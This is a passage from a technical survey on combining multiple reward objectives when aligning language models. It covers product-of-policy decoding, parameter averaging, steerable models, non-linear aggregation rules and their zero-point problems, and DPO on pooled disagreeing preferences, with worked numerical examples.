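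The product over whole responses is 5/8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 3/16 for each response that starts with 1 and 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16 for each response that starts with 0. All four responses are therefore equally likely, so the first token is 1 half the time. A decoder that samples token by token from the combined predictions instead starts with 1 in 5/8 of cases, because the two policies agree about the first token and their later disagreement does not affect that choice.

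An exact decoder would have to sum over all possible continuations, which is as impractical as computing Z(x). Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that uses numbers the decoder already has. Before normalisation, the combined probabilities at each step sum to at most 1, and the sum is smaller when the policies disagree more. Multiplying these sums along a response gives a value ρ, and the exact product is proportional to the token-by-token probability times ρ. The decoder writes several complete responses, starts with the first and considers the others in order. It moves to the next response if its ρ is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new ρ to the old. In the example, one step lowers the share of responses that start with 1 from 62.5% to 53.1%. The procedure is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method, and needs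 no reward model.

They tested the correction on small Gemma 4 models that DPO had specialised for accuracy or brevity on school mathematics problems. Compared with uncorrected decoding, using three candidate responses per problem raised accuracy by about one percentage point and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the correction with 17 candidates made responses more harmless but less helpful, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings. The score can fall because the exact product maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and does so only when the specialists are optimal. The number of candidates needed for an accurate correction can also grow exponentially with response length.

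Hamidieh and colleagues tested the product by comparing it with policies trained directly on the combined reward. They used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and rewards such as vocabulary diversity and readability. For policies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the token-by-token product was closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was in all 32 cases. For policies trained with DPO, this was true in only 13 of 32 cases, even though the product earned a similar reward after an adjustment to its strength. The researchers suspect this is because DPO relies on a fixed set of responses. The algebra is exact for optimal policies, but real DPO policies can be far enough from optimal that their product only roughly approximates the policy trained on the combined reward.

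### Averaging parameters

Running several models at every token takes a lot of compute. Rewarded soups need less because a single model with parameters Σ_i w_i θ_i generates all the text, where θ_i are the parameters of policy i. The policies must have the same architecture and start from the same model.

Averaging parameters has no general link to the product formula, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. But if the policies differ only in a final linear layer, averaging that layer averages the token scores, which gives exactly the token-by-token product. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the KL penalty, in some cases no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. They also describe an easy way to break the method. An attention layer multiplies its query and key matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Averaging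 the original and reversed models equally, however, sets both matrices to zero.

Fine-tuned copies of one model are rarely that far apart, which helps explain why soups often work fairly well. They are less reliable outside the usual range of weights. With weights of 5 and −4, chosen to make the model harmful, MOD still produced coherent text, while the averaged model repeated a single word.

### One model for every weighting

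Another approach trains one model that takes the weights as an input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights at the start of the prompt. During training, their method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights and has the current policy write two responses. Reward models score both on every objective, and the policy takes a DPO step that treats the response with the higher weighted total as the chosen one. Sampling from the current policy avoids one weakness of a fixed dataset, but the method still needs reward models. The label also records only which total is higher, not by how much, so the link to the exact optimum is weaker than in MODPO.

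With a small PaLM 2 model, MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than most alternatives. Averaging the parameters of separate online DPO policies reached higher scores on each single objective but did worse at intermediate trade-offs. MO-ODPO was sensitive to the choice of training weights. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On a summarisation task, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that failed to follow its instructions and settled near one trade-off.

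In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) let the training procedure choose the weights. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts training towards the weights for which the current policy earns the lowest weighted reward. It uses PPO instead of DPO and needs reward models throughout. On BeaverTails with Llama 2 7B, it took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separate RLHF runs, so one MAESTRO run used about as much GPU time as one of the eleven. It also did better on the worst-served weighting than any method Lee and colleagues compared it with.

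In MAESTRO, the adversary chooses which weights the model trains on, but the reward for each response is still the weighted sum. MAESTRO therefore does not pursue the max-min objective, although the word "worst" could suggest that it does. A user who asks for equal weights gets the policy for equal weights, even if one objective does badly under it.

Other steerable methods apply linear weights to something other than rewards. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) weights the DPO losses and lets the user change β after training by mixing the model's scores with the reference model's. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) takes a weighted average of the preference probabilities over a list of responses. If those probabilities follow the rewards in the three-response example, the averaged target is (0.443, 0.443, 0.114), the same as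 the coin flip between policies. C then gets half the probability it has under the weighted reward.

According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), steerable methods typically use fixed weights either to add rewards or to merge policies. The user can choose the weights, but they stay the same for every response the model considers. In the three-response example, the optimal policy gives C its highest probability, 23%, when the weights are equal. The reference policy already produces C a third of the time, so a developer who prefers C would do better to keep the reference policy than to train with any set of weights.

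## What fails when a rule combines the scores of each response

A developer who prefers C, the partial answer in the three-response example, can rank it first by using the lower of each response's two rewards as its score. In general, an aggregation rule g gives a response the combined score R(x,y) = g(r₁(x,y), …, r_m(x,y)).

### The combined score is still one reward

Whatever the rule, R gives each response one fixed number, so the formula for the best policy still holds with R in place of r. If the rule takes the minimum, A, B and C score 1, 1 and 2, and the best policy gives them probabilities proportional to e, e and e², or about (0.21, 0.21, 0.58).

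DPO also works unchanged if annotators compare responses by R itself. They would then choose C over A 73% of the time and split evenly between A and B. The DPO loss would be lowest at the same policy, (0.21, 0.21, 0.58).

Annotators usually compare responses on one objective at a time. The product formula and MODPO use these comparisons to find the best policy when the rule is a weighted sum, but both fail with other rules.

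### Multiplying the policies gives the wrong answer

Xiong and Singh point out that the product formula depends on the rewards being added. The exponential of a sum splits into a product of exponentials, one for each objective, but the exponential of a power mean with p ≠ 1 does not. They conclude that the best policy then has no simple closed form in terms of the single-objective policies. In the example, the equally weighted product gives C a probability of 23%, whereas the best policy for the minimum gives it 58%.

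Another formula that looks promising for the minimum takes the lower of the two policies' probabilities for each response and rescales them to sum to 1. The exponential function is increasing, so the exponential of the lower reward is the lower of the two exponentials. The helpfulness policy is (0.844, 0.042, 0.114) and the harmlessness policy is (0.042, 0.844, 0.114), so the lower probabilities are 0.042, 0.042 and 0.114. Rescaled, these are (0.21, 0.21, 0.58), which is exactly the right answer.

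This is partly luck, because each policy is normalised by its own partition function and the two partition functions happen to be equal here. The correct formula takes the lowest value of Z_i(x) π_i(y|x), and Z_i(x) cannot be determined from the trained policy alone. If every harmlessness reward were 2 points higher, Z₂ would be about 7.4 times as large, but the harmlessness policy would be the same. The shortcut would therefore return the same answer, which would now be wrong.

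### Solving for one reward leaves the partition function behind

MODPO writes the combined reward through its best policy and solves for the reward r_k whose comparisons the developer has. We can try the same with a power mean. Let h(x,y) be the implicit reward of the best policy, so that R(x,y) = h(x,y) + β log Z(x). When p is not zero, solving for r_k gives

r_k(x,y) = [((h(x,y) + β log Z(x))^p − Σ_{i≠k} w_i r_i(x,y)^p) / w_k]^(1/p).

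At p = 1, β log Z(x) is a separate added term, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. At any other p, it is inside a power and does not cancel.

For example, the geometric mean (p = 0) with equal weights is R = √(r₁r₂), so r₁ = (h + β log Z)²/r₂. All three responses in the example score 2, so the best policy is the reference policy, with h = 0 everywhere and log Z = 2. The formula then gives the correct helpfulness rewards of 4, 1 and 2. But if we knew only the policy and guessed log Z = 1, we would get 1, 0.25 and 0.5. We would then predict that annotators find A more helpful than B 68% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. The predicted choices, and therefore the loss, now depend on log Z as well as the policy's probabilities.

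A developer could let the model learn log Z(x) as an extra output, but the data still would not determine a unique policy, even with exact harmlessness rewards. For example, the policy (0.19, 0.53, 0.28) with log Z = 3.0 implies helpfulness rewards of 6, 3 and 4. These have the same gaps as 4, 1 and 2, so they predict every helpfulness comparison equally well. But this policy produces B more than half the time, whereas rewards of 4, 1 and 2 give all three responses equal probability.

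With the minimum, even knowing Z(x) is not enough to recover each objective's reward from the best policy. A scores 1 because its harmlessness reward is 1, and its helpfulness reward could be 1.5 or 40 without changing that score or the best policy. The policy therefore doesn't determine how much more helpful A is than B, so a loss on helpfulness comparisons cannot use the policy's probabilities in place of r₁. In general, r_k cannot be recovered for any response on which another objective is lower.

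### Comparisons do not fix the answer

Comparisons determine each reward only up to an offset that can depend on the prompt, so better algebra would not be enough. Adding 2 to every harmlessness reward in the example would leave the comparisons unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Rewards with 2 added to harmlessness | (4, 3) | (1, 6) | (2, 4) |
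| Original minimum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New minimum | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Original best policy for the minimum | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| New best policy for the minimum | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Every gap in harmlessness is the same as before, so annotators make each choice as often as they did. The best policy for an equally weighted sum also stays at (0.384, 0.384, 0.233). But A now has the highest minimum score instead of C, and C's probability under the best policy for the minimum falls from 58% to 24%. A developer could not determine which of these two policies is correct, even with unlimited separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

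In this example, C comes first only if the offset added to harmlessness is between −1 and 1. A comes first above 1, and B comes first below −1. Once the offset reaches 3, harmlessness is never the lower reward, so the minimum equals helpfulness. A developer could then train for only one objective while believing they were protecting the worse of the two. Since the offset can differ from prompt to prompt, this could happen on some prompts and not others.

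### Why only weighted sums are safe

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They consider several types of user, each with its own reward function, and a rule f that combines the rewards of one response. If f gives the same ordering of responses for every set of rewards consistent with the preferences, then under weak regularity conditions it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant (Proposition 3.1). They conclude that this rules out the max-min rule and the Nash product, and that the average reward across users is the natural choice.

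The proof uses the offsets. Let **r** and **s** be the reward vectors of two responses, and let **c** be a vector with a separate offset for each user type. Adding **c** to both changes no comparison, so the proof requires f(**r** + **c**) − f(**s** + **c**) to be the same for every **c**. Equating its values at **c** = 0 and **c** = −**s** gives

f(**r**) − f(**s**) = f(**r** − **s**) − f(0).

If ψ(**r**) = f(**r**) − f(0), this becomes ψ(**r**) − ψ(**s**) = ψ(**r** − **s**), which is equivalent to ψ(**r** + **s**) = ψ(**r**) + ψ(**s**). A continuous function with this property is linear, so f is affine.

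One step of the proof assumes that the difference keeps its size, but the proposition requires only that the ordering stay the same, which means the difference need only keep its sign. For example, the cube of a weighted sum is not affine, but it always orders responses as the weighted sum does. If only the ordering matters, a continuous rule can be any increasing function of a weighted sum.

The non-linear rules still fail for training, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of the differences. With equal weights, cubing the sum puts A ahead of C by 7.6 points. After we add 2 to harmlessness, A leads by 15.9, so the policy changes even though the ordering stays the same. Shirali and colleagues say they want the same optimal policy for every consistent reward, and the proof's stronger assumption is right for that aim. The minimum and the Nash product fail by either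 standard.

The proof also assumes a set of responses rich enough for the rewards to take any value in an interval. With only a few responses, a non-linear rule can avoid the problem. For example, if one response has higher rewards than another on every objective, the minimum ranks it higher regardless of the offsets. The offsets can change the ranking only when the objectives conflict, which is when a developer needs a rule.

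More importantly, f may use only the rewards of the response it is scoring. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a version of the Nash product that first subtracts each person's lowest reward. In the example, the lowest reward on each objective across the responses is 1, so A and B become (3, 0) and (0, 3), C becomes (1, 1), and C has the highest product. Adding 2 to harmlessness makes no difference, because the subtraction removes it.

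The drawback is that other responses now affect the result. Suppose we add a useless fourth response with rewards (−5, 1). The lowest helpfulness reward is then −5, the products for A, B and C become 0, 18 and 7, and B wins. So the proposition shows that comparisons alone can't define max-min or Nash aims, not that these aims are impossible. A developer has to add something, such as a choice of which responses set the zero points.

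### Which rules need which zero point

Non-linear rules differ in how much extra information they need. If we add the same constant to every objective, the minimum rises by that constant for every response, so the gaps between responses and the best policy stay the same. The minimum therefore needs only a *common* zero point, so that a helpfulness reward of 2 is as good as a harmlessness reward of 2. With two objectives, the only missing number for each prompt is the difference between the two offsets.

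Power means with other values of p below 1 need an absolute zero point for each reward. The table shows how far A and B lead C after we add the same constant to both objectives. A negative number means C is ahead.

| Rule | Add 0 | Add 2 | Add 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
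| Minimum (p = −∞) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For any finite p, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the power mean behave almost like the weighted sum, because these rules depend on the ratios between rewards. Adding 100 to rewards of 4 and 1, for example, gives 104 and 101, which are proportionally almost equal. The zero point therefore affects how much priority the worse objective gets, and a developer who sets p without setting the zero point has not fully specified the trade-off.

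Implicit rewards have no usable zero either. Normalisation alone sets their zero point and makes some of them negative unless the policy equals π_ref. Most power means are undefined for negative values.

Park and colleagues use another family, which also runs from the average to the minimum but needs only a common zero point. With t as the parameter, the combined score is

(1/t) log((e^(t r₁) + … + e^(t r_m))/m).

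As t approaches 0 this becomes the average, and as t falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the score. Park and colleagues call this property *translation independence*, but their formal definition allows a different constant for each person, and this family does not satisfy that stronger condition. At t = −1, A and B score 1.64 and C scores 2. Adding 2 to harmlessness alone raises A to 3.38, B to 1.69 and C to 2.57, so A now ranks above C.

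Power means have the advantage that their ranking does not change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, whereas the ranking under Park's family can change. The ranking under the Nash product stays the same even if each person's rewards are multiplied by a different positive number, which is one reason Zhong and colleagues favour it. But the Bradley-Terry model already fixes the scale of the rewards, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of being chosen. It does not fix the zero point, so for rewards learned from comparisons, it is more useful for the ranking to stay the same when the same number is added to every reward.

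Welfare economists studied the same problem long before language models. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976) compares sets of axioms that differ mainly in what a planner knows about people's well-being. A planner can apply a weighted sum by knowing how much each person gains or loses in moving from one outcome to another, but applying the minimum requires comparing levels of well-being between people to find who is worse off. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that such richer information is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Pairwise choices under the Bradley-Terry model provide gains and losses on each objective, but not the levels needed to apply the minimum.

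### Reward models face the same problem

Training a separate reward model for each objective removes the algebraic difficulty, because a developer can compute r₁ and r₂, apply any rule to them and train the policy on the result without having to recover a reward from a policy. But if the reward models learned from comparisons, the data still don't determine the zero point of each model, which depends instead on details of initialisation and training.

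Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered this problem with a single objective. They trained several reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores, hoping to make it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of all of them at once. Because each model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt, they warn that the median and minimum across models are "meaningless" without a correction. They add a small penalty on the square of r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l), which pulls the average reward in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, do not need this penalty.

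The correction makes sense for Eisenstein's models because they all estimate the same reward, so their zero points should match. But helpfulness and harmlessness are different quantities. If the data contain each pair of responses in the three-response example equally often, the penalty gives both objectives an average of zero, and C has the highest minimum. C would still have the highest minimum after the penalty if every true harmlessness reward were 2 points higher, although A should then come first. The correction gives a consistent answer only by assuming that average helpfulness is as good as average harmlessness.

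Zhong and colleagues also fit explicit rewards, and add a constant C₀ to keep every reward positive. They note that C₀ cancels from all comparisons but can change which policy is best, and their guarantees hold only for the chosen value. They apply their rules to average rewards, but the constant matters for the same reason as in the table above. Choosing a large C₀ to ensure positive rewards also moves the Nash rule closer to a plain sum.

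Xiong and Singh instead replaced every negative score with zero in a baseline that applied a power mean with p = 0.5 directly to the scores of reward models. Of the four methods they compared, this baseline ended furthest from the target in nine of ten settings. They suggest that training stalled because improving a negative score did not increase the combined reward unless the score rose above zero. Adding a constant to the scores would have avoided this, but the result would then have depended on the constant.

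Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make the zero point an explicit choice. They observe that any non-linear transformation of a learned reward depends on the unknown offset, even when there is only one objective. Their solution is to pick a reference response for each objective and score a response by

Σ_i log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i(x,y_i^ref)).

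The offsets cancel inside each difference. Each σ is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference on that objective. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference on every objective. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of winning on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw rewards ranks them equally. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, this rule makes the first about 1.8 times as likely as the second.

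The choice of references can decide which response comes first. If C is the reference for both objectives in the three-response example, A and B each have a 24% chance of beating it on both, and C leads with 25%. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", which corresponds to B. With B as the harmlessness reference and C still the helpfulness reference, the chances of beating both references become 4% for A, 13% for B and 6% for C, so B comes first.

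## What changes when the rule combines average scores

A non-linear rule that scores each response separately still gives every response one fixed number. A rule that combines average rewards does not. If the policy's answers are already very helpful on average, one more helpful answer may add little, and if they are mostly unhelpful, the same answer may add a lot. The objective is now

F(E[r₁], …, E[r_m]) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

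where F is the aggregation rule and each average runs over prompts and over the policy's responses. The reward part is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities, so the formula for the best policy does not apply directly. A close relative of it does.

### Weights that depend on the answer

Suppose F is smooth and π* is the best policy. Let w_i be the slope of F in objective i at π*, meaning how fast F rises when the average of reward i rises and the other averages stay the same. Now move a little probability from response y′ to response y for the same prompt. Per unit of probability moved, F changes by

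Σ_i w_i (r_i(x,y) − r_i(x,y′)),

and the KL penalty changes by

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

At the best policy these two changes must be equal, because otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would improve the objective. Hence Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response to the prompt, which gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

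This is the formula for a weighted sum. A developer using a weighted sum chooses the weights in advance, but here they are the slopes of F at the best policy, which in turn depends on the weights. The same weights apply to every prompt because F depends only on averages over all prompts.

In the three-response example, suppose the rule is F = log E[r₁] + log E[r₂], which ranks averages in the same order as the Nash product. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so each objective's weight is 1 divided by its average. If we guess that both averages are 2.5, the weights are 0.4 each, and the best policy for those weights has averages of 2.37. Updating the weights to 0.42 raises the averages only to 2.38, which still gives weights of about 0.42, so no further update is needed. The resulting policy gives C a probability of 25%.

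### Why a concave rule agrees with some weighted sum

A rule is concave if its graph never rises above any of its tangents. All power means with p ≤ 1 are concave for positive averages, and so is the minimum.

Suppose a policy π* satisfies the formula when the weights are the slopes of F at π*. As with a single reward, the ordinary weighted-sum problem with those weights has exactly one solution, given by the same formula, so that solution is π*. The tangent to F at π* lies on or above F everywhere and touches it at π*, so any policy that did better than π* under F would also do better under the tangent. But the tangent is the weighted sum plus a constant, and no policy does better than π* on the weighted sum. So π* is also the best policy under F.

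The minimum has no slope where two averages are equal, which is often where the best policy lies. It can be written as a choice of weights instead:

min_i E[r_i] = min_w Σ_i w_i E[r_i],

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The max-min objective is then a game in which the developer picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights that make it look worst. The pay-off is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by the minimax theorem it does not matter who moves first. If the adversary does, the developer replies with the best policy for those weights, which is worth the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. The adversary therefore picks the weights that make this value smallest.

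In the three-response example, the value is 3.07 when all the weight is on one objective and lowest, at 2.36, when the weights are equal. The max-min policy for averages is therefore the policy for an equally weighted sum. It gives A and B probabilities of 0.384 each and C 0.233, compared with 0.58 for C under the per-response minimum. Both average rewards are 2.38.

The adversary's choice of weights also explains the gap between 23% and 58%. Under the per-response minimum, the adversary can choose new weights for every response, counting only harmlessness for A and only helpfulness for B. Under averages, it has to use the same weights for all responses, so A's helpfulness can make up for B's lack of it, and B's harmlessness can do the same for A.

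In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) apply the same idea to the generalised Gini function, which sorts the averages and gives the largest weight to the lowest. Its value is the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the objectives, and they show that at least one policy that maximises it also maximises some weighted sum. This result requires policies that can randomise. With Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and no KL penalty, always giving C scores 2, while always giving A or always giving B scores 1.9. C is then the best deterministic choice, although it does not maximise any weighted sum. A coin flip between A and B scores 2.5 and is one of the best policies for equal weights.

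If F is smooth but not concave, its best policy still fits the formula, since the derivation did not use concavity, but other policies may fit it too. For example, F = (E[r₁]² + E[r₂]²)/4 rewards imbalance. With this rule, three policies in the example are consistent with their own slopes. One treats A and B equally and has a value of 2.86 after the penalty. Of the other two, one gives A about 95% of the time and the other gives B about 95% of the time, and both have a value of 3.20. An algorithm that only looks for consistent weights could therefore stop at the balanced policy, which is not the best. Using the adversary does not help either, because a non-concave rule is not a minimum of weighted sums. A developer could run into this problem with a more natural rule, such as one that gives almost no credit for harmlessness until its average passes a threshold.

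### FairDICE as a worked case

FairDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, applies this result in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. It maximises a sum of concave functions u_i, each applied to the average return (total discounted reward) on one objective, minus a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the record. The derivation introduces a variable k_i for each average return and a multiplier μ_i to keep the two equal. At the optimum, μ_i is again a slope, u_i′(k_i). FairDICE learns these multipliers during training, which adds one number to learn per objective.

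Kim and colleagues prove that the weighted sum with weights μ_i and the same penalty has the same unique best policy. They show why the penalty matters with an example that has two actions, with rewards (1, 4) and (3, 1), and uses the sum of logarithms as the rule. Without a penalty, the best policy takes the first action 58% of the time. Its average rewards are 1.83 and 2.75, so the weights are 0.545 and 0.364. But with these weights both actions score 2, so every policy is optimal for the weighted sum, including very unfair ones. When they add a chi-squared penalty towards a record that contains the first action 70% of the time, the best policy takes it 66% of the time, and that policy is the only solution to the weighted sum with the new weights.

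The FairDICE paper tested the result on randomly generated decision problems with 50 states and three goals, each a separate objective. It multiplied each weight FairDICE had found by 1 plus random noise, fixed the weights and solved the problem again as a weighted sum. Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the returns, was highest without noise and fell as the noise grew. In a grid world with three goals, the paper shifted two of the three weights systematically, and welfare again peaked at the weights FairDICE had found. These problems are small enough to solve almost exactly, so the tests check the algebra but provide little evidence about large networks.

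The grid world also gives an idea of how much fairness reduces total return. A policy that maximised the plain sum of returns headed for the nearest goal, while the Nash policy visited all three about equally and had a total return only about 5% lower.

The results on larger problems did not hold up. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that a coding error in the robot-control experiments gave every recorded action the same influence, so the program imitated the data and ignored the learned weights. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error. The corrected method was very sensitive to β, and at most values it did worse than plain imitation. The error did not affect the small discrete problems, where Adema and colleagues largely reproduced the original findings but did not repeat the tests with altered weights.

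### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy improves one average reward without lowering another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of average rewards that such policies achieve. Researchers often say that weighted sums cannot reach the whole front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "limited to the convex regions of the Pareto front". Xiong and Singh write that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one".

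For average rewards and unrestricted stochastic policies, however, every point on the front is optimal for some weighted sum. Choosing at random between two policies gives averages on the straight line between theirs, so the achievable averages form a convex set, and every point on the front of a convex set is optimal for some weights. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is also convex for problems with many steps, where researchers had believed for more than a decade that it might not be. Xiong and Singh's goal is a concave function of averages, so its best policy is also the best policy for some weighted sum, but the developer doesn't know the right weights beforehand.

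Always giving C is not a Pareto-optimal policy, because a coin flip between A and B does better on both averages. C is therefore not a counterexample, even though no weights rank it first. Weighted sums do miss C if the rule applies to each response separately, which may explain some of the confusion.

Weighted sums have a different weakness when there is no penalty. In the example, a weight on helpfulness above one half leads to always giving A, and a weight below one half to always giving B. At exactly one half, all mixtures of A and B tie, so the weight does not determine which one to choose. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give a similar example and conclude that weighted sums offer poor control along such flat stretches of the front.

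Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's choices, which measures how random they are. Each set of weights then has a single best outcome, and a small change in the weights changes it only slightly. In language models, the KL penalty already has this effect. If two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would beat both, because its average scores would be a weighted average of theirs but its KL penalty would be lower than the same weighted average of their penalties.

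The drawback is that the penalty also moves the policy away from the original front, although for a language model this shift is usually intended. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) avoids the shift by penalising deviation from the previous policy at each step, so the penalty shrinks as training converges.

The common claim can be true when policies are restricted. Qiu and colleagues show that it holds for deterministic policies, and it can also hold for neural networks, because a network may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent separately. The one-parameter policy from Gopalan and colleagues is an example. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C must be proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. For any β, the max-min policy for averages is then θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely.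 An equally weighted sum also selects θ = 0 when β = 1, but no weighted sum does when β = 0.1. At that value, equal weights favour a policy that gives A about 99% of the time or one that gives B about 99% of the time.

It is unclear how often large networks have this problem. Experiments by Ambadkar and colleagues suggest that weighted sums miss trade-offs in practice at least partly because of training difficulties. On simulated robot-control tasks, the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Networks that take the weights as an input can also learn to ignore them and behave much the same for every user. Ambadkar and colleagues kept the weighted sum but combined the objectives later in each update, and added a term that encourages different behaviour for different weights. Their method covered more of the front than earlier methods.

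### The zero point still matters

A developer who knew the right weights could combine single-objective DPO policies with the product formula, without a reward model. But comparisons don't provide enough information to find those weights. Suppose again that every harmlessness reward in the example is 2 points higher, which changes no comparison. Under equal weights, average harmlessness would now exceed average helpfulness by 2, so the adversary shifts weight to helpfulness until the two averages are equal, at a helpfulness weight of about 0.86. The best policy becomes (0.755, 0.088, 0.157), with both averages at 3.42, and C's probability falls from 23% to 16%. Once the added constant reaches about 2.4, helpfulness has all the weight and harmlessness no longer affects training.

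But much less information is missing than under the per-response minimum. An offset c_i(x) changes the average of reward i only by its own average over prompts. With two objectives, the developer therefore needs only one number in total for max-min on averages, but one for every prompt for the per-response minimum. Negative rewards are also less of a problem. Adema and colleagues point out that FairDICE can use a logarithm even if some rewards are negative, as long as the average return is positive.

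Each way of supplying the missing number involves a judgement about what counts as equally good. Xiong and Singh assume that a known base policy has the same average reward on every objective. If the example uses the uniform reference policy as its base, this assumption cancels any constant added to harmlessness, and the weights stay equal. Qiu and colleagues favour the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best average achievable on each objective. Adding a constant to an objective's rewards doesn't change the shortfall, but the rule treats the best achievable helpfulness as equivalent to the best achievable harmlessness, and nobody knows either value for a language model. FairDICE starts from numerical rewards, and in the robot-control experiments Kim and colleagues rescaled each objective so that the lowest reward in the data became 0 and the highest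 became 1.

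## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

If a developer wants to optimise a plain average of several groups' rewards, the missing zero points do not matter. The product formula and MODPO can both optimise this average, provided the developer knows which group made each comparison. Many datasets do not record this information. Without it, DPO fits one reward to everyone's choices and generally fails to optimise the average, even with unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution.

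### An average of sigmoids

Suppose two equally large groups compare two responses. The first response's reward is 3 points higher than the second's for one group and 1 point lower for the other, so it is 1 point higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of the first group choose the first response 95% of the time, and members of the second group choose it 27% of the time. In the pooled data, the first response wins 61% of comparisons.

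DPO fits a gap of 0.45, which would make a single annotator choose the first response 61% of the time. This is less than half the true average gap of 1. The pooled rate is an average of sigmoids, but DPO treats it as the sigmoid of an average, and the two differ because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. If the first group's gap rose from 3 to 30, the average gap would rise from 1 to 14.5, but the first response would still win only 63% of comparisons.

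The error can also reverse the order of two responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people rate one response half a point above the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points below. That response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.6 lower.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) work out how much weight each person gets when rewards are linear in features of the responses and the feature differences follow a normal distribution. The fitted preferences are proportional to a weighted average of individual preferences, with more weight on people who choose less predictably. By the paper's formula, the weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so their total influence levels off as those preferences get stronger. Aouad and colleagues conclude instead that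 in the limit the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences.

The error is milder in the three-response example. If the two objectives are the rewards of two equally sized groups of annotators, the pooled annotators choose A over C 57% of the time. DPO then fits a reward gap of 0.30 instead of 0.5, and the policy gives C 27% of the time instead of 23%.

### DPO ranks by Borda count

With three or more responses, there may be no single reward that reproduces all the pooled choice rates, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. DPO can then fit these rates only approximately. Shirali and colleagues, adapting a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, show that its implicit rewards rank responses by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

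The proof takes the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to one response's implicit reward. At the minimum, the policy's predicted win rate for that response, averaged over the alternatives, equals the observed one. A higher implicit reward means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate, which is the Borda count. This order matches people's rewards if everyone has the same reward function, but when people disagree, the Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much.

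Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

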